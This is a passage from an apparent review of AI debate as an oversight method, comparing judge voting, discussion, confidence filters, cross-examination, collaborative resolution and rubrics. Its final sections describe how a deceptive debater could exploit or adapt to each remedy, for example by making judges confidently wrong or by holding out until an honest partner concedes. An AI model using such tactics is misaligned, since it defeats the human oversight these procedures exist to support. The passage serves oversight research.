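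These gains compare groups before and after a debate, so they don't show how much better three judges are than one. A rough calculation suggests that voting contributed little. The individual judges in these groups gained 13 percentage points from the debate. If they went from 45 to 58 percent, independent majorities of three would go from about 43 to 62 percent, almost exactly what the researchers found. On that estimate, a majority vote after a debate was about 4 points more accurate than a single judge. Voting also made the improvement look larger by lowering the starting figure, because a majority vote magnifies errors when most judges are wrong. Confidence weighting produced the right answer in only two more groups than simple voting.

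AISI lists confidence weighting among its open questions. It distinguishes giving less weight to particular choices from giving less weight to people whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. The second approach needs a record of each judge's past verdicts on questions with known answers.

### Discussion among judges

Judges who notice different things in a transcript could, in principle, correct one another. Carro and colleagues had people read a debate and then discuss it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, in groups of two to four. Of 127 people, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In another condition, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

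Discussion could do harm when the judges were copies of one AI model. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 percent, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Minority judges whom the researchers had given a true general belief gave up right answers more often than those given a false one adopted right answers, even though the judges with the true belief were more confident on average.

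Panels of seven mixed models did better, improving from 58 to 64 percent through discussion. But the researchers had also given the mixed judges different demographic descriptions, so either the different models or the different descriptions could explain the gain. Enlarging panels from three judges to seven had no clear effect on final accuracy under any method.

### Nine AI judges, two opinions

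Using models from different companies doesn't make their votes independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 pairs was the one most often chosen by 100 people. If $\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges carry as much information as

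$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. The panel was right 72 percent of the time, whereas Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. The best single model did as well as the panel.

Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence than it looked, since they were wrong 9 percent of the time when all nine gave the same answer. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of models from different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike, and more sophisticated ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on such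 tasks.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a different panel, whose ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges of answers to school and science questions. Majority voting raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, from about 89 percent, and discussion between the judges lowered accuracy in every version tested. None of these tasks was an AI debate, but AI judges with the same blind spots would probably miss the same omissions in a debate transcript.

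### Verdicts that judges are sure of

A developer could instead let judges abstain, or discard verdicts given with low confidence. Carro and colleagues applied the second method to the human judgments they had already collected. Of all the judgments, 61.3 percent were right, compared with 74.0 percent of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 and 75.0 percent of those at 85 or more.

Verdicts that met the stricter threshold were right 75 percent of the time, but only 27.6 percent of verdicts met it. Based on these figures, the discarded verdicts were right about 56 percent of the time. The developer would need about 360 judgments to collect 100 usable verdicts. The remaining questions would probably also be easier, and people need debate most for hard questions.

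Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judge has seen all the arguments. People who read only half the case about the school merger were more confident than those who read all of it. Confidence also rose after consultancy and after discussion among judges, but accuracy did not, so filtering verdicts by confidence at that point would keep more of them without making them more accurate.

Disagreement between two separate debates is a more direct warning about selection. Suppose each debate gives the right verdict 60 percent of the time, and the developer keeps a verdict only when both debates reach it. The debates agree 52 percent of the time, and 69 percent of the verdicts kept are right. But if each debate is right only 45 percent of the time, just 40 percent of the verdicts kept are right. This method, too, can't detect an error that every debate shares.

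In training, the developer also has to decide how many points each debater gets when the judge abstains. If each gets half a point, a debater who expects to lose can gain by confusing the judge into abstaining.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Cross-examination stops a debater from changing what its words mean partway through. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a debater who claims there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says that three lie "between 0 and 5" and two lie "between 5 and 10", then counts 5 in whichever range the opponent attacks. Each defence is correct on its own, but together they count 5 twice.

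Under cross-examination, the opponent asks a copy of the debater, saved before the attack, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the first range holds only two primes, and if it says no, the second holds only one. The opponent can then attack whichever statement the answer contradicts, and quote the answer if the debater later gives a different one.

The judge doesn't see the questioning, and only the useful answers take up space in the transcript. This could also help with omissions. In the ten-fact example, X's advocate might ask how many of the ten facts favour each answer and quote the reply in one line. A false count would give X's advocate a specific claim to attack. The advocate still has to know what to ask, so cross-examination can't recover a fact that neither debater knows.

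The main human evidence on cross-examination comes from the OpenAI trials, where Barnes and Christiano thought it looked promising. They approximated a saved copy by letting debaters return to an earlier round and replay the debate when an answer seemed to depend on what had happened since. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep asking to go back. AISI notes that later human experiments, such as those by Michael and colleagues, did not use cross-examination, and asks researchers to test whether its benefit can be repeated. One risk to examine is that a question could be so obscure that two copies of an honest debater would answer it differently.

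### Working on the disagreement together

A debater whose goal is to win has an incentive to omit inconvenient facts. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that incentive by asking two models to find the right answer together. The models first answered a question separately, and the researchers kept the questions that exactly one model got right. In each turn, both models read the other's argument, looked for the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and either kept their answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns. A weaker AI judge then read the exchange and answered the question.

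Across 620 difficult exam questions, two pairs of models and two judges, the judges were right 62.1 percent of the time on average. They were right 49.2 percent of the time after a debate and 57.0 percent of the time after reading two cases written separately.

The advantage of working together over debating depended on the judge. The researchers compared three judges using one of the pairs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When the pair worked together instead of debating, the weakest judge's accuracy rose by 6.3 points, but the two stronger judges' accuracy fell by 3.7 and 2.8 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict itself.

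The judge had little left to decide by the end, because the models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases. GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Most of the remaining errors were therefore what Jiang and colleagues call "agreement traps", in which both models settled on the wrong answer. Always accepting the answer of each pair's more accurate model would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the joint procedure, although a developer wouldn't always know which model was more accurate.

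The procedure makes the verdict depend less on how each side selects its arguments and more on whether the models reason well and honestly, which Jiang and colleagues assume they do. A deceptive model could keep its answer until an honest partner concedes.

### Deciding in advance what to look for

A checklist or scoring rubric gives the judge a list of points to settle before choosing a winner. For a detective story, it might list each suspect's motive, opportunity and alibi, along with any physical evidence. The judge would then see from an empty line that something was missing. Without a list, judges may miss such gaps even when the word limit is high and they feel confident.

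Courts have long used similar devices. Trial judges tell jurors which elements the prosecution must prove, and some verdict forms ask separate questions about the facts instead of only who should win. This suggests that ordinary people can work through a structured decision, but the correct verdict in a trial is rarely known, so it is usually impossible to check whether the structure made verdicts more accurate.

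Some earlier research is consistent with this. In Brenner and colleagues' experiment, asking participants about the absent side's arguments reduced the effect of reading only one side. The observer in Antić and Chakraborty's model did better by deciding beforehand which aspect counted. In the debates about *The Diamond Necklace*, a line for physical evidence might have drawn more judges' attention to the dents in the carpet.

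None of this tests a rubric with human judges of AI debates. To test one, researchers could give half the judges a list of points to consider and see whether their verdicts varied less between debates on the same question, without becoming less accurate. Somebody must also know in advance which points matter, and that may be the hardest part when the question is beyond the judge's understanding. A judge who follows an incomplete list could overlook a decisive fact that doesn't fit under any heading.

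### Debaters who adapt

All these remedies become less reliable once training rewards debaters for beating them. Random speaking order and random assignment of judges should hold up best, because a debater can't influence either. Simultaneous turns and cross-examination have a similar strength, because the debater must commit itself before it knows what it will face. The stability limits used in recursive debate also share this strength, because the organisers fix them in advance. A debater can still adapt to cross-examination by giving answers too vague to contradict, unless the judge counts evasion against it.

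Majority voting can increase the reward for debaters who adapt to the judges. Suppose a debater learns a trick that lowers the true side's chance of winning each judge's vote from 60 to 45 percent. With a single judge, the true side's chance of winning the debate falls by 15 points. With nine independent judges, its chance of winning the majority falls by 35 points, from 73 to 38 percent. Using varied judges helps only if the trick fails on enough of them.

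Confidence filters are weaker still, because a debater can learn to make judges confident in wrong verdicts. A fixed rubric encourages debaters to put something plausible under every heading. Changing the headings without warning would make that harder, but it would also make it harder for honest debaters to supply what the judge needs. Collaboration depends most on honesty, so it offers the least protection against a model that has learned to deceive.

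Before relying on a remedy, developers can test whether a dishonest debater can adapt to it. *Can we trust the judge* describes a proposal by Buhl and colleagues to hold one debater fixed while training the other to find flaws that a human judge might miss. The same method could train a dishonest debater against a particular remedy. The "agent score difference" from *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) measures how far a procedure favours truth-telling over deception, and researchers could calculate it before and after this training.

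Such training would need more verdicts than people could supply. Developers would probably have to train the dishonest debater against AI judges and then show its most successful debates to people, much as Liu and colleagues screened their altered detective stories on six models first. This approach would miss any trick that works on people but not on AI judges.
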